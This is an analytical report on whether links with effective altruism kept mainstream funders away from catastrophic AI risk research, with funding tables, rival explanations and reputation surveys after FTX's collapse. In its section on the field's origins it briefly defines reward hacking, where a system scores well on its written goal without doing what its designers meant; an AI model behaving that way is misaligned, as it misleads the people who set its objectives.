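# Did the Link with Effective Altruism Deter Mainstream Funders from Catastrophic AI Risk Research?

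## What is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

Catastrophic AI risk research is technical and policy research on harms from artificial intelligence on the scale of mass death, loss of human control or extinction. The technical side includes making AI systems robust, working out what happens inside them, and keeping their behaviour in line with human intentions, usually called alignment. The policy side is part of AI governance, the study and design of laws, institutions and norms for developing and using AI. Much of AI governance has nothing to do with catastrophe. AI ethics, a neighbouring and sometimes hostile field, deals with present harms such as bias, surveillance and loss of privacy.

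Private donors paid for much of the early work on catastrophic risk, and from about 2016 Open Philanthropy outweighed the rest. This grantmaker, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, put its grants to the field at $330 million by 2023. Funding concentration, the share of a field's money that comes from its largest funder or funders, was therefore high. Few conventional funders supported the field. These are foundations and public agencies, such as Ford, MacArthur and the US National Science Foundation, with no roots in the circles described next.

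Open Philanthropy grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement named in 2011 that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find how to do the most good. Effective altruists first focused largely on global poverty and animal welfare, and later came to treat AI as a leading cause. Many choose among causes by asking how important a problem is, how tractable it is, and how neglected it is, meaning how little money and effort others already put into it. Some also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists give a very high priority to preventing extinction because it would cut off every later generation, but a person can worry about AI catastrophe without being a longtermist.

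The rationalist community, centered on the website LessWrong and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, is older than EA and overlaps with it. Its members wrote much of the early work on AI risk. Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. According to Campos and Schiff, the institute first aimed to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, then turned to its dangers in 2005.

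### The deterrence claim

The deterrence claim is that conventional funders stayed out of catastrophic AI risk research because of its association with effective altruism. Spelled out, it is a chain of four links:

1. People who followed the subject came to identify the research with EA.
2. Conventional funders knew of the connection and thought it a liability, either to their reputation or because it would mark them as partisans.
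3. Some of them therefore declined grants that they would otherwise have made.
4. Their absence kept the funding concentrated, and this made the research look still more like the movement's property.

Any of these can be true without the next one being true. A foundation president may know who pays for AI safety and dislike the idea of being associated with them, but have had no intention of funding the subject anyway. In that case the dislike did not affect the funding decision. The main difficulty is that the grants funders "would otherwise have made" never existed.

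The amount of money lost also matters. A single lost grant of $200,000 would show that the link with effective altruism deterred somebody, but it would not explain why one donor supplied so much of the field's money. To explain that, the refused grants would have to total enough to have visibly changed that donor's share.

The presence of EA money where conventional money is absent also does little to support the claim. People who look for neglected causes will end up in fields that other funders have left alone. We would see the same pattern even if no foundation had ever thought about the movement.

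The claim that the link deterred funders could mean two things. Funders may have feared scandal or ridicule by association, such as being named in a newspaper beside a disgraced donor or laughed at by their peers. Or they may have seen the field as the project of a single ideology and not wanted to join it, whatever others thought.

Fear of scandal can hardly explain decisions from the years when few people had heard of EA and no scandal had yet disgraced it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement, has surveyed how many people know of it. *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* estimates that in April 2022, 6.7 percent of US adults had heard of EA on a loose standard and 2.6 percent on a strict one. Among people with graduate degrees, the loose figure was 11.7 percent. The researchers thought these estimates were more likely too high than too low, because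 respondents are good at guessing what "effective altruism" means from the name. Seven months later, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major EA donor, collapsed. Even after that, few Americans knew of the movement. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* gives a figure of about 3 percent for October 2023, or 1 percent on a stricter test, and reports no dramatic rise since 2022.

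These surveys are poor evidence of what funders knew, because foundation staff were probably far more likely than most people to have met effective altruists. The surveys are better evidence about the risk to a foundation's reputation among ordinary Americans, which was small because more than nine in ten of them had never heard of the movement. But surveys of the public can't measure the risk of embarrassment before trustees, journalists or other foundations.

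FTX seems to have lowered opinions of effective altruism (EA) somewhat among people who knew of both. In a Rethink Priorities survey conducted between February and April 2025, respondents who clearly understood EA gave it an average rating of 4.4 if they also knew of FTX and 5.6 if they did not. Even so, 65 to 70 percent of those aware of EA felt positive about it.

Dislike of the movement's ideas goes back further. *The Elitist Philanthropy of So-Called Effective Altruism* (Berger and Penna, 2013) called its approach "moralistic, hyper-rationalistic, top-down". Both writers worked at Charity Navigator, which rates American charities, and they published in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, a magazine about the non-profit world. A commenter on *The lack of EA in US private foundations*, a post on the movement's own forum, attributes the hostility to effective altruists and the charity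 evaluator GiveWell drawing attention to the philanthropic sector's poor performance. Some people in philanthropy were therefore hostile to the movement nine years before FTX collapsed. But they objected to ranking charities and causes against each other, and it does not follow that anyone held this against a proposal on AI.

Campos and Schiff repeat a criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture" and hold the rationalist community partly responsible. A funder who agreed might well decline to join the field, but that would not obviously be deterrence by association. If a foundation rejects longtermism and believes that the research makes sense only to longtermists, it is turning the research down on the merits as it sees them. The association itself is a deterrent only if the foundation would have backed the same research from other people, arguing from other premises.

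Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, gives the partisan form of the worry at least some support. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that money is less interchangeable in policy work than in delivering services, because a donor's identity affects how much influence a grantee has. In its examples, right-of-centre groups do better with identifiably right-of-centre donors, and European groups with European donors. These examples concern the disadvantage to a grantee who takes the money, so evidence for deterrence would still have to show a disadvantage to potential new funders.

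### Rival explanations

Five other explanations would also leave the field with few conventional funders.

- Speculative evidence: nobody can check a grant against catastrophes that have not happened, whereas environmental funders, as Campos and Schiff point out, can count wildlife or measure carbon emissions.
- Poor fit with funders' missions: many foundations must keep to a fixed subject or a fixed place, so that a foundation for the schools of one state has no programme under which to pay for AI research.
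- Lack of technical staff: judging the proposals takes knowledge of machine learning, and even specialist funders of AI risk work struggle to hire people who have it.
- Ties to AI companies: researchers and company staff move in the same circles, and a funder may doubt a grantee's independence or expect it to turn commercial.
- Crowding out: a funder stays away because it believes that another funder already meets the need.

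Several of these explanations can apply at once, and deterrence can apply too. A programme officer might think the evidence is weak, have no colleague who can assess the proposal, and also dislike effective altruism.

Funders' worry about companies is at least documented. Large foundations often ask Stella Biderman, who runs the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?" OpenAI began as a non-profit and restructured in 2019 to take investors' money. *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025) attributes these funders' wariness to the prospect of a charity becoming a business.

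### What each explanation predicts

Four kinds of evidence could help distinguish the explanations: what funders say in public and in private, whether new funders kept entering the field after the movement's reputation fell in November 2022, how similar fields without the EA label fared, and whether funders backed the same work under another name.

| Explanation | What funders say | After November 2022 | Similar fields without the label | Same work, another name |
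|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of scandal or ridicule | In private, that the company is the trouble; in public, something blander | New funders slow down or leave | Find funders | Finds funders |
| Dislike of one ideology's project | Criticism of the movement's ideas, from well before 2022 | Little change | Find funders | Finds funders only if people and premises change too |
| Speculative evidence | That they cannot judge results | Entry follows the evidence about AI | Struggle too, if equally speculative | Still struggles |
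| Poor fit | "Outside our mission" | Little change | Struggle too, however respectable | Finds funders only if the new name brings it inside an existing programme |
| Lack of technical staff | That they cannot assess proposals | Entry follows hiring | Struggle if highly technical | Still struggles |
| Ties to AI companies | Doubts about independence | Entry follows events at the companies | Find funders if free of industry | Finds funders if free of the companies |
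| Crowding out | That somebody else has it covered | New funders step in, since a large donor has gone | Find funders where no donor dominates | Still struggles while the large donor stays |

The two explanations differ most in what they predict after FTX collapsed in November 2022. If funders feared scandal, the collapse should have kept them away. If they had been leaving the field to its rich patrons, the loss of one of those patrons should have brought them in. But OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, and interest in all kinds of AI rose sharply while effective altruism's reputation fell. A rise in new funders after that date is therefore weak evidence against deterrence, because the rise might have been larger without the collapse. A fall would be much stronger evidence for deterrence, because it would have happened despite growing interest in AI.

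A second test of crowding out is how funders respond to evidence that more money is needed. Coefficient Giving has said publicly that Good Ventures passes over some good opportunities, including some conservative groups working on AI policy, and that many of its grantees want only a minority of their funding from any single source. It has sometimes matched other donors' gifts one for one. A funder who learned this, and who had stayed away only because the need seemed to be met, would have good reason to reconsider.

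Name changes are an imperfect natural experiment. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes prominent organisations and people recasting themselves as working on "AI safety" and leaving out effective altruism. If mainstream funding then arrives, the old label may have been the obstacle. But these groups are also building larger staffs and wider political alliances, either of which might attract a funder, and a foundation that looks up the founders will still find the link to effective altruism. A new name can also make a proposal fit a funder's programme better. A foundation with a programme on national security may have room for a proposal about AI and weapons but none for the same proposal framed as concern for future generations.

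It also matters whether the work funded under the other name is the same work. By 2017 the Omidyar Network, the Knight Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had put $26 million into the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative at Harvard and MIT, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Evidently AI itself did not deter them, which is some evidence against the explanation that funders generally lacked the staff or understanding. But grants for AI ethics cannot show that they would have funded research on extinction if someone outside effective altruism had proposed it. The funding of EleutherAI is more direct evidence, though it is only one case. Both Omidyar and Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, have supported it, so sharing a grantee with Open Philanthropy did not deter Omidyar.

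### Why refusals leave little record

Foundations publish the grants they make but not the applications they reject. Many possible grants also end without a formal rejection, because an organisation reads a foundation's guidelines and never applies, or a programme officer lets the conversation lapse after one friendly call. Most funders reject most proposals, for many different reasons, so even a rejection letter is weak evidence of why a funder said no unless it gives the reason, and the stated reason may not be the real one.

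"Outside our mission" is the hardest reason to interpret. AI risk research does fall outside many foundations' missions, but a tactful officer would also give this reason if the real objection were to the applicant's ties to effective altruism. Climate change gives some idea of how often foundations use it when there are no such ties to object to. *Much Alarm, Less Action* (Orensten, Malmgren and Lopez, 2022) reports a survey of foundation leaders for the Center for Effective Philanthropy, which is not part of effective altruism despite its name. The leaders were overwhelmingly concerned about the climate. Yet *Where Are Foundations on Climate Change?* reports that most of those whose foundations did not fund climate work saw it as outside their mission. So a foundation that gave this reason for not funding AI risk research was giving a common one, and we should not treat it as a veiled objection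 to EA without further evidence.

Applicants are the other possible source, but they have their own reasons to slant what they report, since blaming effective altruism's bad reputation for a lost grant is more comfortable than blaming a weak proposal. Their accounts are stronger evidence when they include the funder's actual words and a date.

A funder's silence about EA is weak evidence either way, because the funder may never have considered the field, or may have avoided it for fear of embarrassment and not want to say so. Coefficient Giving's appeal for more donors does not mention the link with EA as a reason why others have held back. The group may not have found the link to be an obstacle, but an organisation trying to attract other donors is also unlikely to say that its own reputation puts them off. Campos and Schiff had less reason to be tactful. They discuss the missing feedback,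 the shortage of technical grantmakers and the ties to companies, but never say that foundations stayed away because of EA. Their omission is slightly stronger evidence, though they were writing about the donors already in the field rather than the ones who stayed out.

Better evidence would come from people who could speak freely, such as retired programme officers or respondents to a confidential survey. The best evidence would be a refusal from before November 2022 in which the programme officer named effective altruism as the reason, followed by a grant from the same foundation for much the same research by people with no connection to the movement.

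## Who paid for research on catastrophic AI risk?

By the best available count, Open Philanthropy supplied about 70 to 80 percent of philanthropic funding for catastrophic AI risk research from 2017 to 2023. This estimate is rough because it relies on lists of funders that effective altruists already knew. There seems to be no published share for AI governance alone.

### Private money before 2016

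Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was one of the early private donors. Campos and Schiff call him the lead donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and he was also the first investor in the AI company DeepMind.

In 2014, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute still did almost all the work, and spent an estimated $1.75 million between them, according to the Center for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). It puts spending at $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. These estimates cover only groups that set out to reduce the risk of extinction or similar disaster from superintelligent machines. They exclude near-term policy work and computer scientists who studied verification or transparency for other reasons. They include company research, at a very rough $300,000 per researcher.

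Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, which studies risks from advanced technologies, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Pour $583 Million Into Artificial Intelligence Programs and Research*. This was three times what the whole field spent that year. The institute's grants led to more small technical projects, mostly at universities, though grantees took years to spend the money. The Center for Effective Altruism assumed that they spent none of it in 2015 and 37 percent in 2016.

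People who had made fortunes in technology were the field's main funders before Open Philanthropy came to dominate it, so that dominance can't explain why few conventional foundations funded the research in those years. But the field was so small then that few foundations can have had a proposal to turn down.

### Open Philanthropy, CSET and FTX

Open Philanthropy gave some money through the Future of Life Institute in 2015 and explained its case for a larger programme in 2016. McAleese (2023), in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, puts the organisation's AI safety grants since 2017 at about $336 million, close to the $330 million in Campos and Schiff. These grants were about 12 percent of Open Philanthropy's total giving. The median grant was $257,000 and the mean was $1.67 million, so a few very large grants make up much of the total.

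The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received some of the largest grants. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start this think tank, which advises policymakers on technology and national security and began with AI. Georgetown announced it in *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*. Open Philanthropy argued in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that security officials often cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents and arms races. It also conceded that the risks of advanced AI were "speculative and poorly understood", so the grant might be premature.

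Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021. That August, CSET announced another $42 million, for a total of more than $100 million from 2019 to 2025. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists the amount as $38.92 million, and neither organisation explains the difference. Using the lower figure, the three grants come to $101.9 million, about 30 percent of McAleese's total for Open Philanthropy. CSET also thanked the Hewlett Foundation for its support, so at least one conventional foundation backed a centre whose main funder was Open Philanthropy.

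A second very large donor, the FTX Future Fund, appeared in February 2022. It drew on the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the FTX exchange. McAleese estimates that the fund made about $32 million of AI safety grants by August, but warns that this may be too high because some grantees may never have received the money. The fund shut in November, when FTX went bankrupt. By comparison, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in all of 2023.

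Most of the lost funding was money that people had expected but not yet received. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) estimates the loss at several hundred million dollars a year across all of effective altruism's causes. It also quotes the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who had heard from grantmakers for years that they were short of people and projects to fund, not money, but by mid-2023 was hearing the opposite. This is word of mouth, but a foundation that asked around in 2021 could easily have concluded that the field did not need its help.

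### Open Philanthropy's share up to 2023

McAleese gives totals for four funds, which add up to $431 million. Open Philanthropy accounts for $336 million, or 78 percent. The others are FTX, the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($53 million), whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and the Long-Term Future Fund (about $10 million), an effective altruist fund that makes small grants.

Other choices about what to include give very different answers. All the inputs below are McAleese's.

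| What goes into the total | Total | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|
| Four main funds, 2017 to 2023 | $431M | 78% |
| The same, plus $44.6M in large gifts to MIRI and the Future of Life Institute | $476M | 71% |
| The same, plus one gift of $665M to the Future of Life Institute | $1,141M | 29% |
| Three main funds, 2023 only | $80M | 57% |
| 2023, plus AI companies, universities and the US National Science Foundation | $123M | 37% |

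The $665 million was a gift of cryptocurrency in 2021, and McAleese left it off his chart. That seems right here, because an endowment doesn't fund research until somebody spends it, and the institute gave out only about $5 million in 2024, according to McAleese's table.

The company figure, $32 million a year, is an estimate of what the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture would have cost as non-profits. McAleese guessed that the teams had between 25 and 95 people in total and doubled their salaries to account for overheads, which gave a range of $19 million to $54 million. Company spending is part of the field's size, but it provides little evidence about deterrence because foundations would not have funded a company's safety team anyway.

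University money is harder to count, and more of it might come from conventional funders. McAleese's best guess for academic research funded from outside effective altruism is about $1 million a year, but his range goes up to $64 million. He believes that most academic groups in the field relied on grants from funders such as Open Philanthropy. He also cites someone else's rough calculation that academia contributes about as much as effective altruism does, because universities do so much related work on subjects such as robustness and transparency. If that were right, Open Philanthropy's share would fall by nearly half. The National Science Foundation added $10 million in 2023 through a programme that Open Philanthropy partly financed.

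A more general problem with using these shares to test the deterrence claim is that McAleese says he concentrates on effective altruism's funds and the leading AI companies. His totals would leave out a conventional foundation that paid for similar research under a heading like cybersecurity or responsible AI. They therefore probably overstate Open Philanthropy's share, though it is hard to say by how much.

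Other errors make Open Philanthropy's share look too small. McAleese found $111.2 million for the whole field in 2024, but Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Open Philanthropy alone committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding that year. Even if none of McAleese's $111.2 million came from Open Philanthropy, which is certainly false, adding the two figures would put its share at 60 percent. The two sources may define the field differently, but McAleese's count, which is based on published grants, evidently missed a lot of Open Philanthropy's money.

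Annual totals also depend on whether a multi-year grant is counted in full when awarded or spread over its term. Researchers at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, used Open Philanthropy's database to estimate that the movement spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. The CSET grant of that January was $55 million by itself. The estimate makes sense if the grant is counted as $11 million a year for five years, but a table of grants by award date will show a spike in 2019 and too little afterwards.

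### Governance alone

The best source on governance funding is Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which lists 37 grants between 2015 and 2020 that were at least partly for AI governance. Staff judged that 22 of these went almost entirely to governance, and 14 of those 22 date from 2020. Many recipients were long-established institutions, including RAND, Stanford, the Wilson Center and the World Economic Forum. Other funders have published nothing comparable, so Open Philanthropy's share of total governance funding cannot be calculated.

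Open Philanthropy supplied more than half of the governance money from the four funds in McAleese's count. Its grants to CSET alone came to $101.9 million, while the other three funds gave $95 million to AI safety of every kind. Open Philanthropy's share was probably much higher than half, since a good part of that $95 million went to technical research.

This depends on counting CSET's work as catastrophic risk research, which is debatable because much of it concerns current security policy. Open Philanthropy says it supports governance work that might reduce catastrophic risk, whether or not the people doing it care about that risk. By this definition, the field also includes a lot of ordinary policy research, including research that conventional foundations paid for, and Open Philanthropy's share would be far lower. The higher share applies to work funded because of catastrophic risk.

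In 2020, Open Philanthropy said it was understandable that so few people in AI governance shared its focus, because the issues were speculative, lay beyond most planning horizons and might be impossible to forecast. It was writing about researchers and practitioners more than funders, but its explanation did not involve effective altruism.

### 2025 and 2026

The sums are now far larger. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI safety work in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that the organisation is on track to give away $2 billion across all causes that year. AI safety would therefore receive about half, compared with 12 percent up to 2023.

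The figures below are for eleven funders' giving to AI safety. They come from what the funders have published or, where the funders have published nothing, from guesses.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Formerly Open Philanthropy | $400M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
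| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Fund financed by Jaan Tallinn | $35M | $30M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | $30M | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund with many donors | $10M | No estimate |
| Manifund | Online platform for grants | $6M | $6M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Maker of small grants | $3M | No estimate |
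| Lightcone Commons | New fund; early donors include Tallinn and Moskovitz | $0 | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation | $0 | $4M |
| Total | | $554M | $1,780M |

Coefficient's share is about 72 percent in 2025 (400 of 554) and about 56 percent in 2026 (1,000 of 1,780). Some dollars appear twice, because Coefficient supports BlueDot and the Tactical Opportunities Fund has made grants through Manifund, but these rows are too small to change the shares much.

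The 2025 share changes fairly little if we use other figures for Coefficient's grants. The $400 million comes from its public grants. Coefficient's own figure of $351 million would make the share 70 percent. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), a hostile article in a socialist magazine, reports that nearly $490 million of Coefficient's 2025 grants went to "long-term and existential risk". That would make the share 76 percent, but the category includes other dangers such as pandemics.

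The drop to 56 percent is much less certain because it depends mainly on estimates for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. The Longview figure doubles its total for the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation figure is a guess based on $130 million of grants so far and a plan to give away $1 billion across all causes. If both gave half the amounts in the table, Coefficient's share would be 68 percent. Coefficient's billion also includes money for later years, such as $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. A recent $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, nearly equals everything Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2024.

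The grantmaker's share is also not quite the share of Moskovitz and Tuna, because Coefficient works with other donors too.

Schmidt Sciences is the only funder on this list that looks much like a conventional one. Its $10 million was under 2 percent of the 2025 total, and its expected $20 million is about 1 percent of the 2026 total. The list is meant for people looking for AI safety grants, so it may well omit general foundations with one or two relevant grantees. But those foundations would need to have given a great deal to raise the conventional share much.

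### A critic's total

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a technology and culture writer who is critical of the field, has spent years mapping what she regards as an "AI doom" ecosystem. Fortune (2025) reported her estimate that Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin had put more than $1 billion into it. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, cited her research when he argued that public distrust of AI had been manufactured. In October 2026 she published a new map totaling $2.9 billion, of which Coefficient accounts for about 71 percent.

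Her 71 percent covers many years of grants and includes money that funders have only projected, so it measures something different from the 72 percent for 2025. Applied to her total of $2.9 billion, it gives about $2.1 billion for Coefficient. McAleese's $336 million and Coefficient's own figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to only $855 million, and the billion expected for 2026 raises this to about $1.9 billion. So a total like hers probably consists largely of money from 2026, some of it not yet granted when she published.

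She also uses a different boundary, covering the hundreds of groups that press for strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it, which could include campaigning groups that do no research. Large unspent gifts can also inflate a cumulative total. The $665 million for the Future of Life Institute, if included, accounts for more than half of $1 billion before any money from Open Philanthropy is added.

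A critic and people inside the field both arrive at about 70 percent. Their agreement is some confirmation of the figure, but weaker than two independent counts would provide, because they rely on many of the same published grants.

### Beside climate philanthropy

In 2025 Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it and Good Ventures made up "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, without giving a percentage. It estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to address climate change in 2023 (between $9 billion and $15 billion) as they gave to AI safety and security in 2024.

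That ratio implies a total for AI safety and security of $450 million to $750 million, several times McAleese's $111.2 million for the same year. Coefficient's own $168 million would then be 22 to 37 percent of the field's funding. Either Coefficient used a much broader definition of AI safety and security for this comparison, or the ratio is very rough. By McAleese's total, climate work received 80 to 135 times as much as AI safety. If climate giving has stayed at its 2023 level, the $1.78 billion expected for AI safety in 2026 would lower the ratio to between 5 and 8.

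Other funders would have had to give another $241 million between 2017 and 2023, or about $34 million a year, to reduce Open Philanthropy's share of the four-fund total from 78 to 50 percent. This gives a sense of how much money deterrence would have to account for. The annual sum was large for the AI field at the time, but it is less than half of one percent of what philanthropists gave to climate work in 2023, and a few large foundations could have supplied it together.

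## How did the research come to be identified with effective altruism?

People identify catastrophic AI risk research with effective altruism mainly because effective altruists built much of the field. They supplied most of its money, trained many of its newcomers and ran several of the forums where its researchers exchanged ideas. By the end of 2023, academics and journalists often described the research as an effective altruist project. We know much less about whether mainstream funders had noticed the connection, or minded it, especially before 2022.

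### Shared people, books and forums

The worry about catastrophic AI risk is much older than effective altruism. In a 1960 essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines would come closer to dominating people as they became more capable. But hardly anyone worked on the problem full time until the 2000s. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and credits a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning their concerns into a technical agenda. That paper set out five problems, such as reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the goal its designers wrote down without doing what they meant. Its writers worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, so a funder could have encountered the subject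 that year as ordinary computer science.

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute shared people with effective altruism from the beginning. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the institute, founded Giving What We Can with William MacAskill in 2009. The effective altruism movement grew out of that organization, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Ord later wrote *The Precipice*, a book about the risk of human extinction.

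That book became part of a reading list for newcomers, along with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the works of MacAskill. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the field from outside, describes the usual route into it in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. Most of the people she and her colleagues came across had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics or philosophy. They had started with blogs and moved on to the books, and many worked at technology companies. They posted research on web forums without peer review, and others quickly built on it.

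Anyone who joined the field this way would have known about effective altruism, but the connection was harder to see from outside. Ahmed had met such people for years as a graduate student at Berkeley, and remembers them on the edges of academic conversations. She says the community was not that big even in 2022, when her study began. Since they seemed marginal even to a technology researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area, a programme officer in New York may not have thought about them at all.

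Rationalists and effective altruists claim the field as their own work. *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?* (2025), a LessWrong post, credits them with the first significant efforts to build it. Some of their critics agree. Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who shared the field's concern about catastrophe but had fallen out with effective altruism's leading thinkers over method, wrote in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) that existential risk was "a field funded, populated, and driven by EAs". She also argued that the movement used think tanks and media outlets to get its ideas past institutional safeguards against bias. A foundation officer who read her essay would have learned that the field had few independent people to fund.

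### How academics have described the field

The most detailed academic account is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Ahmed and four colleagues. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined its recruitment through forums and careers advice, its forecasts of AI progress, its research papers and its prize competitions. They conclude that ideas from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk are foundational to AI safety, and that the community's members carry those ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

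The way the team chose what to study makes the connection look stronger. Ahmed told Overthink that they began their search for people doing AI safety work with the FTX Future Fund. A search that starts from an effective altruist donor will mostly find people with ties to effective altruism and tend to miss a computer scientist who studies the robustness of neural networks on a government grant. The study is therefore good evidence of how the movement's part of the field worked, but weaker evidence of how large that part was.

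Other academics objected more to the research than to the people doing it. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, an editorial in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued for a sociotechnical approach, which would study AI systems together with the people and institutions around them. Alondra Nelson had recently led the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, so foundations were likely to take her views seriously. But a foundation that turned the research down for the editorial's reasons would be judging it on its merits rather than by its link with effective altruism.

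People inside the field often concede that it is insular. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, lists insularity and pushing fringe views among the mistakes they thought the community had made. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that by building an intellectual world outside universities, AI safety researchers escaped academia's drawbacks but may also have lost some of its strengths. *Mind the Gap!* maps co-authorship in AI ethics and AI safety and finds two largely separate clusters, with about 83 percent of links staying within one or the other.

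Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a harsher criticism in 2024, when they placed effective altruism among seven ideologies that they trace to the eugenics movement. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Black racism and AI, adopts their argument. For a foundation that supports racial justice, this criticism could be much more serious than ridicule for funding science fiction. Its grantees could plausibly object to a grant for AI safety, though I know of no published case.

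These descriptions are less independent than they look. *Contesting AI Safety* relies on Ahmed and her colleagues for its picture of the field's culture, and *Whose Safety?* uses the same term, "epistemic community". They also all date from 2023 or later, when Open Philanthropy had been the dominant funder for about six years. They don't show what a foundation thought in 2017, when the field had received much less outside attention.

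### What FTX did to the movement's reputation

Sam Bankman-Fried did more than anyone else in 2022 to publicise effective altruism, and then to embarrass it. Ahmed and colleagues partly credit his Future Fund with bringing the movement's ideas about AI into the mainstream that year. His company FTX collapsed in November, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later, so the story was in the news throughout the period when politicians and the public first took a serious interest in AI risk.

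Several surveys have tried to measure the damage FTX's collapse did to effective altruism. *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a June 2023 post on the movement's forum, collects early results for members, students and the public. Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024), in *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, surveyed members again a year later. YouGov has polled the general public, though *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* criticises that poll. Rethink Priorities has run two large surveys of the public, the first published as *Pulse 2024*.

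| Who answered | When | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the movement | December 2022 | Satisfaction down by 0.5 to 1 point out of 10; over 30% had substantially lost trust in its public figures or leaders | *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?* |
| Students, 233 of whom had come across EA | November 2022 to February 2023 | 13 of the 233 mentioned FTX or its founder | *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?* |
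| 1,000 Americans | 2023 | 22% said they were familiar with EA; 81% of those who had heard of it approved | YouGov, in *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* |
| Members of the movement | December 2023 to January 2024 | Satisfaction of 6.77 out of 10, against 6.99 at the end of 2022 | Moss and colleagues |
| 4,890 US adults | July to September 2024 | Of those who clearly knew EA, 51% positive and 38% negative | *Pulse 2024* |
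| About 5,600 US adults | February to April 2025 | Of those who knew EA, 65–70% positive and 20–28% negative | Rethink Priorities |

Members of the movement reacted most strongly. Among 951 who rated their satisfaction both before and after the collapse, 43 percent gave a lower score afterwards and 4 percent gave a higher one. But we can infer little from this about funders who had never been members.

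The figures for the public rest on very few people, because under 1 percent of the 4,890 respondents in 2024, or fewer than about 50, clearly knew what effective altruism was. The apparent improvement between 2024 and 2025 could easily be chance, and Rethink Priorities found no reliable change. The YouGov result counts too many people, because it includes everyone who claims to know the term. In the 2025 survey, 8 percent of people claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up.

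Surveys from before and after FTX's collapse found that the public's opinion of effective altruism, among those who had heard of it, did not fall and may have risen slightly. Opinion was lower among people who also knew about FTX, by about one and a half standard deviations in the early data, though with large uncertainty. FTX may not have caused this difference, since people who follow business news closely may have viewed the movement differently anyway. But foundation officers probably resemble the people who knew about FTX more than they resemble the average American, so the figures for the general public likely understate how much the scandal affected them.

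No survey in the table asked people who decide on grants. When a reader of the June 2023 post asked whether anyone planned to survey machine learning researchers or academics at leading universities, a co-author replied that they knew of no such plans. The post also mentions hearsay that FTX had unusually spooked people who work in policy, which seems plausible to me because their work depends on politicians' trust.

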